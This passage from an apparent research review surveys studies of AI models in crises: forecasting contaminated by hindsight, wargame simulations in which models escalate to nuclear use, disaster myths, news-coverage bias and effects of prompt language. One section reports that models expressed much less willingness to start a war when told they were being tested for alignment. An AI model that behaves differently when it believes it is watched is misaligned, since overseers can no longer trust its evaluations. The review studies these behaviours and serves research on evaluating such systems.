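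The size of the gap depends partly on Soufan's method. He represented each subject by a single search topic, so a second topic about the fighting would have raised the conflict share. A headline about an airstrike that drove people from their homes counted as conflict, not living conditions. Lebanese outlets supplied only 6.9 percent of the articles, and the Arabic press may have covered daily life much more fully. Still, these choices would have to explain a very large difference, and the result held when he left out the first five days, which had the heaviest coverage.

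### Asking a model to forget

Past crises would make convenient tests for an AI agent if it could judge them without using what it knows about their outcomes. Researchers have tried telling models to use only what was known before a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works.

In one study, nine models answered 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some questions were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability a model gave and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

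The models did better on the questions whose answers they could have learned. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 removed 48 percent of this advantage, and the remaining 52 percent is hindsight leakage.

Leakage was worst on questions about politics and geopolitics, the category most relevant to wars. The instruction removed only 33 percent of the advantage on these questions, compared with 91 percent on business questions. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress. If they are right, the crises that people have written most about are the least suitable for testing.

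Reading a model's explanation does not reveal the problem. When the team asked models to reason step by step under the date limit, more than 98 percent of the explanations did not mention later events, yet the advantage remained. Models trained to reason kept a larger advantage than the others when they answered directly (0.086 against 0.064 in Brier score).

The later questions might have been harder, so the team also looked at questions settled in the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data had ended by then, while DeepSeek-V3.2's still covered most or all of the period. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, even though it did slightly worse on questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data. The comparison covers only two models, but the result is hard to explain without leakage.

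An agent may do well on a reconstruction of the 2008 banking crisis because its training data include accounts of what happened. Knowledge of the outcome could also distort training cases that a model writes about past events, since the model may make the option that worked look too attractive. Researchers can avoid this leakage by using models trained only on text from before the event, which a later section discusses, or by using an event that happened after the model was trained.

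### A war that began after training

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* takes the second approach. It covers the war that began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The training data of all five models in the study ended before then. Li, Li and Zhou picked 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, partly by interviewing five people in the Middle East about what they remembered most vividly. At each moment, the models received news published up to then and estimated the probability of several developments. The study included 42 checkable questions.

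The researchers deliberately kept conflicting reports and several outlets' stories about the same event. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and when it became too long for the models, the researchers dropped the oldest articles. The collection is closer than a history to what a decision-maker faces, although it includes only published news and no private logs or intelligence.

The score for each question was 1 minus the difference between the model's probability and the outcome. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for a model that always answered 50 percent.

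| Theme | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries and crossing of thresholds | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

Li, Li and Zhou attribute the stronger economic results to clearer cause and effect, such as damage to a gas plant raising gas prices. The economic questions may also have been easier. One asked whether attacks on a refinery and a tanker could make oil prices volatile, which few people would have doubted. The difference is only suggestive, because one group had nine questions and another had seven, all about one week of one war.

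The models did worst at the point when nine countries had become involved and Israeli troops had entered Lebanon. All of them rated further expansion as likely, and their average score was 0.55, barely better than always answering 50 percent. The researchers allowed at least a week for events to happen, and a longer wait could have changed some of the recorded outcomes.

Before the strikes, the models all predicted a fairly swift resolution, and GPT-5.4 rated a limited nuclear agreement negotiated through Oman as the most likely one. By March 6, they generally predicted a fragile pause in four to eight weeks and no lasting settlement for months or years.

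Part of the early optimism came from news reports on February 27 of "significant progress" in talks in Geneva, which proved misleading. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave these reports considerable weight, but in Claude Sonnet 4.6's analysis, the military buildup had gone too far for diplomacy to remain the main American strategy. The strikes began on February 28. A historian could reasonably give the Geneva reports one sentence, and a model that learned about the war from that history would get little practice in judging how far to believe them.

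### Forecasting and acting

Questions about the future avoid hindsight leakage, because nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasters answer. Li, Li and Zhou cite ForecastBench, a 2024 test of this kind in which language models did substantially worse than expert human forecasters. That result is two years old, so it is a poor guide to how well current models forecast.

A model that forecasts as well as the best people could still act badly. A forecaster receives a precise question and waits for the answer, but an agent has to decide which questions matter and consider how bad each mistake would be, and its actions may change the outcome.

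For example, the hospital's agent might estimate a probability *p* that the new disease spreads through the air. If it does and the hospital lacks masks, the expected harm is *M*. If it spreads by touch and the hospital lacks gowns, the expected harm is *G*. An agent that can buy only one of the two should choose masks when

p × M > (1 − p) × G.

If *M* is ten infections among staff and *G* is three, masks are the better choice whenever *p* is above 23 percent. If *M* is three and *G* is ten, *p* has to be above 77 percent. Two agents with identical forecasts could therefore be right to buy different things, and nobody could tell from a perfect forecasting record whether either had judged the harms correctly.

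A model can also identify a danger and then disregard it. In one of Payne's simulated nuclear crises, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn.

### Simulated wars

In simulations, models have to make decisions as well as predictions. Three simulation studies give very different impressions of how readily models escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) asked models for single decisions about business, sport and military disputes. In his 2026 study, he put two models in charge of rival nuclear powers.

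| | Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Payne, 2025 | Payne, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 | GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Task | Eight countries, 14 turns | One choice at a time | Two countries, up to 40 turns |
| Options | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Size | 10 runs per model in each of 3 scenarios | 2,550 choices | 21 games |
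| Reward for escalating | Changes in military capacity, political stability and other measures | None on average | Territory |
| Extreme choices | Nuclear actions at most 0.21% of the total, but about 7% for GPT-4-Base | The most escalatory option in 13 of 965 military answers | Tactical nuclear weapons used in 95% of games |

Rivera and colleagues told each model that it was a decision-maker whose actions would have real consequences, and did not mention that it was in a simulation. They gave every action a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. No model showed a statistically significant de-escalation in any scenario, and some scores jumped by more than half in a single turn.

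In his 2025 study, Payne gave restraint and escalation the same expected value. The options were a certain gain of half a point, a 50 percent chance of one point, and a 25 percent chance of two points. In a dispute at sea, models chose to negotiate in 55 percent of answers when the prompt described an opportunity and in 24 percent when it described a threat. Nearly all the other answers matched the opponent's move without going beyond it. But in a sports final, models that were losing chose an all-out attack 86 percent of the time. The effect of wording disappeared when the prompts contained only mathematics.

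In the 2026 simulations, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a lead of five points won the game. Some prompts included a warning to the attacking side that its opportunity might not come again. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which is striking, but the rules also made conceding a poor way to win.

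GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It never chose all-out nuclear war, although the program's random accidents twice escalated a lesser choice to that level. Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out nuclear war once.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models without using a game. They gave the models 76 escalation scenarios in which real countries made the decisions and there was no opponent to beat. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, but none recommended using them in as many as 2 percent. When the team asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence of what a model generally does.

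### Did scholarship teach models to escalate?

Rivera and colleagues hypothesize that models escalate because scholars write mostly about escalation. The best evidence for this in their study is that GPT-4-Base, a base model without later safety training, took nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time, while the finished GPT-4 took none. This suggests that the tendency comes from pretraining, but not that scholarship is the source, since GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it", which sounds more like an internet joke than a journal article.

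Payne raises a similar possibility about Cold War strategists, many of whom treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. He also suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained human leaders, or may simply be calculating how to win.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* comes closest to testing the effect of the literature. Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral 7B, and added an approximately 50-word summary of research on escalation to its prompt. The average escalation score fell by 8 percent. But the summary was advice on avoiding misunderstandings, and including advice in a prompt is different from training a model on thousands of articles. Their other changes had larger effects. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57 percent, and making its choice of words less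 random reduced it by 48 percent. The model's training did not change, so much of the escalation depended on how people used it.

Differences between models also suggest that scholarship isn't the only influence on their recommendations. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All the developers could draw on much the same public scholarship, so the differences probably come more from how they selected their data and what they did after pretraining. Scholarship could still have pushed every model in the same direction.

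The country in the deciding role also affects the models' answers. The models in the 2025 benchmark often recommended more escalation for the United States and Britain than for China and Russia. In the 2026 benchmark, nuclear options were most common for North Korea, at 31 percent, and least common for the United States, at about 10 percent. A general lean towards escalation would not produce either pattern. Some of the differences may be sensible because countries have different nuclear policies. The language of the prompt can also change the answer. Jensen and colleagues say that their design cannot show whether training data caused the differences.

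Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this hypothesis. Such a test would resemble the experiment in which Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents and retrained a model. Researchers could train one model on a corpus with its usual writing about escalation, and another on a corpus in which accounts of settled disputes replaced part of that writing. Both models would then play the same games, with the same prompts and no built-in reward for force. If they escalated equally often, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

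For now, the game's rules and the goals in the prompt explain more of the differences between these simulations than scholarship does. This fits the games described in War on the Rocks, in which giving one side a different goal changed how the models behaved.

### When a model is told it is being tested

Models may also choose differently in a test than in a real crisis. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" at the beginning.

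With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3. It fell for every model, and from 26.8 to nearly zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This was mainly because success and public support had less effect on the answers. The effect of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

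The sentence both announces a test and identifies the values being tested. Chupilkin notes that his design cannot separate these effects, and he does not treat the result as proof of deception. A model might respond the same way to a real leader who asked it to keep human values in mind.

Even so, the result makes all the simulations harder to interpret. A model may show more restraint than it would in use if it treats the scenario as a safety test, and less if it treats it as a strategy game. Rivera and colleagues did not tell their models that the scenario was simulated, but the countries were named after colors, which could have revealed this. Researchers could measure part of this effect by running each scenario with and without signs of a test, as Chupilkin did, and reporting both results.

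## Disaster myths in text and in models' beliefs about people

An agent that helps run an evacuation has to predict what ordinary people will do. Many accounts of disasters are a poor guide to this. A disaster myth is a widespread belief about behavior in disasters that field research contradicts. The best-known myths are that people panic, that they loot, and that victims wait helplessly for rescue.

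### What people do in disasters

American sociologists began studying disasters around 1950, when federal agencies wanted to know whether the public would panic after a nuclear attack. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) reviews what the sociologists found. By the 1960s, they had good evidence that panic was not a problem in disasters. Residents did much of the search and rescue, communities became more united, and crime was lower than in normal times. In a 1972 article for *Psychology Today*, E. L. Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, two pioneers of the field, contrasted these findings with the disaster myths.

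Observers often mistake sensible behavior for panic. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, people searched urgently for information, and some commentators called this panic. People outside a danger zone also tend to leave, because they are cautious or don't trust the warning. Researchers call this an evacuation shadow, and they first documented it after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979.

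After disasters, many more people hear about looting than experience it. Milsten, Kang and Nemeth (2024), in *Maladaptive behaviors in disasters*, cite interviews conducted after tornadoes struck Arkansas in 1952. In the affected areas, 58 percent of people had heard of looting, but only 9 percent had lost property they thought looters might have taken. After Japan's earthquake and tsunami of 2011, the crime rate in the affected areas fell by 18.2 percent from the previous year, compared with 6.6 percent nationally. Police busy with a disaster may record fewer crimes, so the true fall could have been smaller.

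### When panic and looting do happen

People do sometimes panic in the strict sense of fleeing without regard for anyone else. Quarantelli argued in the 1950s that this happens when people believe they may soon be trapped, that nobody can stop the threat, and that they are on their own.

Quarantelli's encyclopedia entry *Looting and antisocial behavior in disasters* distinguishes looting in disasters from looting in riots. Looters in a riot act openly, in large numbers and with local support. In a disaster they are few and secretive, they usually come from outside, and residents strongly condemn them. The best-known exception is the looting on the Caribbean island of St. Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. The storm destroyed most of the island's buildings, the government almost stopped working, and survivors did not know when help would come. St. Croix already had a high crime rate and deep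 class resentments. Other places that Hugo hit hard had no such looting.

Milsten and colleagues conclude that some looting is likely in places that already have severe inequality, high crime and a weak or corrupt police force. They add that after Chile's 2010 earthquake, looting broke out in the city of Concepción, where trust among residents had been low, but there was less of it in regions with more trust. Sepulveda, who studied the same earthquake, notes that it led to more volunteering and donations as well as the looting of supermarkets.

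There is little research behind these conclusions. In their systematic review, *Looting and antisocial behavior after disasters*, Sheikhi, Javanbakhtian and Heidari (2025) started with 2,467 records and included eight studies. These emphasized residents' economic circumstances, trust and social ties, the media, and ways to prevent looting. In *Conflict or consensus?*, Van Brown (2019) rejects the classic view, arguing that widespread looting has followed some disasters and that the early research predates today's inequality and unrest.

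A recent case gives her some support. eNCA's *Looting, theft in Venezuela's earthquake zone add to tragedy* (2026) quotes a man who said people were looting while his family was removing bodies. A news report cannot show how common this was, but it is a reason not to treat every account of looting as a myth. A model that had learned "looting is a myth" could be badly wrong about a disaster where looting is widespread, as it was on St. Croix.

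### Hurricane Katrina

Tierney and colleagues studied how three newspapers covered New Orleans in the two weeks after Hurricane Katrina struck on August 29, 2005. Early stories described looters running wild, and later ones described armed gangs and compared the city to a war zone. News organizations reported multiple murders and the rape of children in the Superdome, a stadium used as a shelter, but these reports turned out to be groundless. The captions in one widely circulated set of photographs used "looting" for Black people taking goods and "finding" for white people doing the same.

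Officials acted on these stories and similar rumors. Louisiana's governor had initially put search and rescue first. Within three days of the storm, she and the city's mayor ordered police to pursue lawbreakers instead. Military police later took over the convention center, where many residents had sheltered, and searched hundreds of them for weapons, drugs and alcohol. Tierney and colleagues write that the order to the police directly affected stranded people's chances of survival, though they do not estimate how many died because of it.

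They wrote soon after the storm and chose quotations they considered typical instead of counting stories. They acknowledged that nobody yet had solid data on how much looting had occurred. Later research that Milsten and colleagues summarize found looting, mostly of businesses, but also found that the press had greatly exaggerated it. The city's murder rate fell immediately after the storm, rose for six months and then returned to its earlier level.

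### How a myth could pass into a model

A model could learn these myths because news and fiction repeat them so often. Tierney and colleagues found that nearly all disaster reporting mentions looting. Even a story about a peaceful aftermath can spread the myth by crediting the National Guard with preventing looting that would probably never have happened. Reporters can also turn one incident into a trend. Scientific American's *There Goes Hurricane Florence; Here Come the Disaster Myths* criticizes a television station's headline, "Looting already starts as Florence arrives". Few newsrooms have a specialist in how people behave in disasters. Disaster films show the same behavior. Pan and colleagues found that models often give only the better-documented of two rival answers, which suggests that thousands of such stories could outweigh a few journal articles.

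But the training data also contain the corrections. Sociologists have published them for decades, and the *Boston Globe* ran an article questioning the Katrina stories less than two weeks after the storm. The quality filters that Wettig and colleagues compared remove much of the news and keep more of the explanatory writing, which should favor the corrections.

The two kinds of text may affect a model in different situations. Corrections include both the question of whether people panic and the answer that they rarely do, while news stories and films usually treat panic as a given. The question "Do people panic in disasters?" closely matches the wording of the corrections, but a request to draft an evacuation plan may have more in common with text that assumes panic. A model could then answer the question correctly and still write a plan based on the myth. This is only a hypothesis, but if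 it is right, a quiz would not be enough to show whether a model is free of the myth.

### Quizzes and crisis advice

The quiz closest to this topic covers popular psychology. Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether each of 50 common myths was true, such as the belief that people use only 10 percent of their brains, in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*. The models accepted between 8 and 24 percent of the myths, while people accepted 63 percent in one set of results and 51 percent in another.

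Koopman and Zuccon then had a language model write passages for or against each myth and included a passage with the question. The table shows the share of myths that each model accepted.

| Model | Question alone | With a passage against the myth | With a passage for the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 0% | 51% |
| Llama 4 | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 8% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 0% | 65% |

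Three of the four models became much more likely to accept a myth after reading a passage that supported it. The same could happen to an agent that reads live news during a hurricane, because it would have stories of looters in its context and the sociological research on disasters only in its training data.

The quiz has weaknesses as evidence about disasters. All 50 statements counted as false, so a model that tended to answer "false" would have done well without knowing anything. The myths also came from a popular book that debunks them, so their corrections are probably easier to find than those of disaster myths. Only one statement concerned emergencies, claiming that more bystanders make help more likely.

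Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *RESPONSE*, tested practical advice. They showed people photographs of disasters and asked them to name the main problem, a missing resource, and what to do immediately, after a week and after a month. Each solution could have at most 15 words, and environmental engineers checked a sample of them. Fifty raters compared people's answers with GPT-4's on 100 questions for each of the three time frames.

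| When the advice applies | Would follow GPT-4's advice | Would follow the person's advice | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 37.3% | 56.8% | 5.9% |
| After a week | 58.0% | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| After a month | 57.9% | 30.0% | 12.0% |

The first figure, 37 percent, measures which advice the raters preferred, though Diallo and colleagues call it correctness. Neither the raters nor the people who wrote the reference answers were emergency managers. GPT-4 is also several generations old now.

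One answer in the benchmark bears on the myth of helpless victims. Asked how to protect a home near a river from flooding, a person suggested sandbags, while GPT-4 advised avoiding contact and reporting to the authorities, which would leave the resident waiting for help. A single answer doesn't establish a pattern, and the benchmark did not test what models expect crowds to do.

### Simulated civilians

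Researchers also use language models to simulate the public in an emergency, and some assume that panic is a major danger. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) write in *When Cognitive Graphs Meet LLMs* that the spread of panic often does more harm than the disaster itself. They tried to predict when 9,065 Twitter users would panic during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. In their data, at most 665 users were panicking at the same time, but a language model with a simple prompt predicted a peak of 3,187, nearly five times as many. Their own system, which used the language model for only one step of the calculation, predicted 712.

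*Psychology-driven LLM Agents for Explainable Panic Prediction on Social Media* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same hurricane, found that models can also underestimate panic. When prompted directly, they classed too many users as calm. The two studies set different tasks, so whether models overestimate or underestimate panic may depend more on the task than on any fixed belief about people.

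The word "panic" is also a problem in both studies. Users counted as having panicked if they posted a single tweet with that label, and about 36 percent of them did. But someone can write a frightened tweet and then calmly pack a bag and check on a neighbor. An agent trained on simulated people built from such labels might learn to treat fear as panic.

Panic in a simulation can also come from the designer's settings. In *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) gave each member of a simulated crowd a personality and had a language model decide how that person would react to others nearby. Whether an ambiguous alarm led to panic depended on the personalities in the prompts, and the results also varied with the model used. Durupinar notes that the simulation still needs to be checked against real crowds.

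Simulated people can also be too agreeable. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared group chats generated by eight models with human conversations and found that the models' chats were more positive and more repetitive. When the models invented participants, between 27 and 62 percent were professionals, who make up about 10 percent of the world's workers. Farm workers and people in elementary jobs make up 40 percent of workers but were at most 6.4 percent of the invented participants. Books have a similar imbalance, which Bian and colleagues think is one source of the bias.

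These were ordinary chats, not emergencies. If a simulated evacuation had the same bias, it might look realistic because people do tend to cooperate in disasters. But it could omit many of the people who cannot afford to leave, and planners might then send too few buses.

Few studies compare such simulations with what people did in real evacuations. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys from three wildfires. Its system estimates how threatened each person felt, predicts whether that person stayed or left, and uses a record of its earlier mistakes. It performed about 20 percent better on average than traditional statistical models. However, because it learned from survey answers, its results do not show what a model would assume about evacuees without them. The paper also cites research in which models overestimated how rational people are, an error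 quite unlike the panic myth. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026) also bases its simulated evacuees on recorded behavior, including route choices in virtual-reality fires and people's movements before, during and after wildfires.

### Withholding a warning

The panic myth does most harm when it delays a warning. Suppose an agent monitors a dam above a town and puts the probability that the dam will fail at *q*. It should warn residents when

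q × L > C + p × K,

where *L* is the harm that a warning would prevent if the dam failed, *C* is the cost of evacuating, *p* is the probability that the warning causes panic, and *K* is the harm that panic would do.

With invented values of 100 for *L*, 2 for *C* and 30 for *K*, an agent that puts the chance of panic at 1 percent should warn people once *q* exceeds 2.3 percent. An agent that puts it at 80 percent would wait until *q* exceeded 26 percent. If engineers estimated a 10 percent chance of failure, only the first agent would warn the town. If the dam held, the second agent would learn nothing from its mistake, because it would never see how residents responded to a warning.

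Human officials make the same error. Tierney and colleagues report that fear of panic can lead officials to delay warnings and withhold information about risks. The looting myth can make even a prompt warning less effective, because some residents who fear looting stay behind to guard their homes.

No published experiment seems to test directly whether language models believe disaster myths, let alone whether they act on them. A good test would have two parts. First, researchers would ask a model to judge statements about how people behave in disasters, half of them true and half false. Then they would put the same model in charge of a dam, without mentioning panic, and vary the dam's chance of failure to find the lowest probability at which the model warned the town below.

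The researchers would repeat the second part with one extra sentence in the prompt, saying that people rarely panic after a warning. This should make little difference to a model that already applies the correction. If a model did well on the questions but issued warnings much earlier with the sentence added, it had probably learned the correction without applying it. The researchers would also need to try an unrelated sentence of the same length, in case any addition to the prompt changed the model's decisions. Some scenarios should resemble St. Croix, where planning for looting would be reasonable, so that a model could not pass by dismissing every risk of disorder.

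## Whose crises are written about, and in which languages

Journalists shape training data by how they describe disasters, as the looting stories show, and by which disasters they cover. If a flood kills many people but gets no coverage, crawlers have little text about it to copy.

### Deaths, wealth and trade

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, set out to extend a study by Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) of American television news from 1968 to 2002. The earlier study found that a disaster in Africa needed about 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage.

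Cai and colleagues searched about 42 million online articles in English, Spanish and French from the first half of 2020 for coverage of 188 natural disasters and 282 terrorist attacks listed in three databases. For each event, a program picked out articles published within seven days of its start that contained a word for that kind of event and the name of a place in the country where it happened. They then used GPT-3.5 to check, from the headline and first three sentences, whether each article discussed the event. This left 27,441 articles.

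Most events got very little attention. The median event had 13 articles in English and none in French. Cyclone Amphan, which killed 90 people in India, had 2,723 articles across the three languages. The Taal volcano eruption in the Philippines, with one recorded death, had almost as many.

The team then compared coverage with 47 characteristics of the countries involved. For disasters in American news, the number of deaths mattered most, and richer countries also got more coverage. A disaster in Nigeria needed 10 times as many deaths as one in Russia to get equal attention, and a terrorist attack needed 21 times as many. Once the analysis included wealth, being in Africa made no significant difference. This suggests that news archives contain little about poor countries in general, not only African ones. But wealth did not predict disaster coverage in French. For terrorist attacks, trade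 between the reporting country and the country attacked predicted coverage in all three languages.

These figures come from six months in which the pandemic dominated the news. The databases are also imperfect. The one for terrorist attacks relies on media reports, so an attack that nobody reported is missing from both sides of the comparison. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) acknowledges a similar limit in estimates of war deaths, which cannot account for events that reporters missed entirely. The true skew could therefore be larger than measured.

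### Landslides in German newspapers

German newspapers show a similar imbalance over a much longer period. Madureira, Niekler and colleagues (2026), in *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands*, collected 54,806 articles published between 2000 and 2024 about landslides abroad. Ten countries accounted for 58.5 percent of the coverage, while 92 of the 244 countries and territories on the team's list had none.

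The team grouped the articles into 4,567 "news events", each a run of coverage in one country with no gap longer than four days. Italy had 314, Switzerland 306, Austria 237, the Philippines 153 and Indonesia 136. Southern and Western Europe had more landslide coverage than would be expected from a disaster database and a World Bank hazard map, and South-Eastern Asia had less.

German readers have good reasons to care about landslides in the Alps, but an archive skewed toward them becomes a problem when a model uses it to learn where landslides happen and what they are like.

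In *The Newsworthiness of Brazilian Distress*, Madureira, Niekler and colleagues (2026) found 88 news events in 2,118 German articles about fires and landslides in Brazil. Of these events, 27 began within five days of the start of a disaster in EM-DAT, an international database, and 21 matched an entry in Brazil's national database. They summarize this as a match rate of around 28 percent.

That figure is the share of news events that could be explained using the databases, not the share of Brazilian disasters that German newspapers covered. Many of the other news events were not about a new disaster. At least 13 were follow-up coverage of the 2019 collapse of a mining dam at Brumadinho. At least 21 of the 30 news events about fires concerned wildfires in the Amazon region, often their total over a period rather than a particular fire.

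Many disasters in the databases matched no news event. Brazil's own database lists 199 landslides and 615 fires for the period. Coverage was also uneven within the country. At least 47 of the 58 landslide news events concerned the Southeast, which includes Rio de Janeiro. A model trained on these articles would encounter the facts about Brumadinho many times, which makes them easier to recall, but would learn nothing about most of Brazil's other landslides.

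### English archives and English-language news

Specialist archives could fill gaps in the news, but they are skewed too. In *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records*, Andreozzi, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) processed 10,000 documents from PreventionWeb, the United Nations' library on reducing disaster risk. Of these, 9,891 (98.9 percent) were in English, 52 in Spanish, 27 in Arabic, 16 in Japanese and 14 in French. The full collection has more than 80,000 items, and the team took documents in the order they had entered its system, so the share of English in the whole collection may differ.

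The language of an archive shows who wrote its documents and for whom better than it shows where the disasters happened, since an English report can describe a flood in Bangladesh. An almost entirely English archive will contain few of the notices and meeting records that local officials write in their own languages, which are the documents most likely to show how a decision looked at the time. Even in this archive, the team's program found a specific, checkable disaster in only 19 percent of the documents, although it read just the first 12,000 characters of each.

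In coverage of the war in Ukraine, an article's language is also a poor guide to its viewpoint. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues, 2026) contains 246,229 articles from eleven outlets in Russia, Ukraine, the United States, Britain and China. A quarter are in Russian or Mandarin. None are in Ukrainian, because the team used the English editions of the three Ukrainian outlets.

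About 60 percent of the English articles came from two Russian outlets, TASS and Sputnik. This reflects Mohanty and colleagues' choice of sources, which included only CNN and the *Financial Times* from the West. Still, a developer who kept only English text, as Olmo 3's developers did with their web pages, would discard the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* and keep TASS. Mohanty and colleagues found that the outlets seldom refuted one another directly. They chose different topics and assigned responsibility differently, so a model could learn both accounts of an event without seeing any text that compares them.

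### Asking about the same war in another language

If models learn different accounts from different languages, the language of a question should affect the answer. To test this, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They asked in Hebrew and Arabic about Israeli strikes, and in Turkish and Kurdish about Turkish strikes.

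The model's estimates were 34 percent (± 11 points) lower when it was asked in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. It was also more likely in the attacker's language to deny that a strike had happened or to describe an attack by the other side. GPT-4 showed the same trends in a simpler check.

The figure was lower in the attacker's language in both cases. The total amount of text in each language cannot explain this, because Turkish has about five times as many speakers as Kurmanji, the Kurdish language in the study, but Arabic has about 40 times as many as Hebrew.

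When Steinert and Kazenwadel checked Arabic news from the days after each strike, they found that the model's death tolls were too high in both Hebrew and Arabic. The lower Hebrew figures were therefore closer on average to what the Arabic press had reported, and were not evidence that the Hebrew answers hid deaths. Steinert and Kazenwadel suspect that the model confused lesser-known strikes with deadlier, more famous ones, or gave running totals for the whole conflict. The two languages probably differ in which attacks are famous, and because the model recalls obscure events poorly, its errors differed between them too.

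Both models are now old, and the study covers only two conflicts, chosen partly because their sides are clearly divided by language. But newer models are also inconsistent across languages. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to evaluate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Across 67,200 responses, he found that the language of the question could change a model's assessment. This may happen because the model learned different things in each language, or because it fits its answer to what a speaker of that language would probably like to hear.

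*WarBias* (2026) found a similar difference in how models depict people affected by war. It tested six models for stereotypes about veterans and people displaced within Ukraine. In Ukrainian, four of the models preferred stereotypical sentences about at least one of these groups, while results for English translations of the same items were mostly balanced. A humanitarian agency that tested its model only in English could miss the problem.

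### Nuclear decisions in four languages

The language of a prompt can affect the actions a model recommends as well as its estimates. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise an imaginary country in the last round of a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. The country was losing, level or already winning, depending on the version, and each model played each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese.

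The table shows how often some of the models recommended a launch.

| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, level | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
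| Gemini Pro 3.1, winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Japanese made the three Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 more cautious in at least one situation. The other five models launched in most runs whatever the language. Some languages also made models less cautious. When it was already winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in about half of its English runs but in every French and Portuguese run.

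Touchent also told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When the model was in the winning position and the prompt was in English, it launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. A flawed translation cannot explain this drop, because the prompts differed only in the language named in the instruction. But adding the seemingly neutral instruction to reason in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, about as much as changing the language to Japanese lowered it.

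Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons concentrates on their victims. For example, Japanese Wikipedia has articles on surviving pianos and streetcars whose names include *hibaku*, a prefix for things exposed to the atomic bombs. In the winning position, Claude Sonnet used moral language in 80 percent of its Japanese answers and 43 percent of its English ones.

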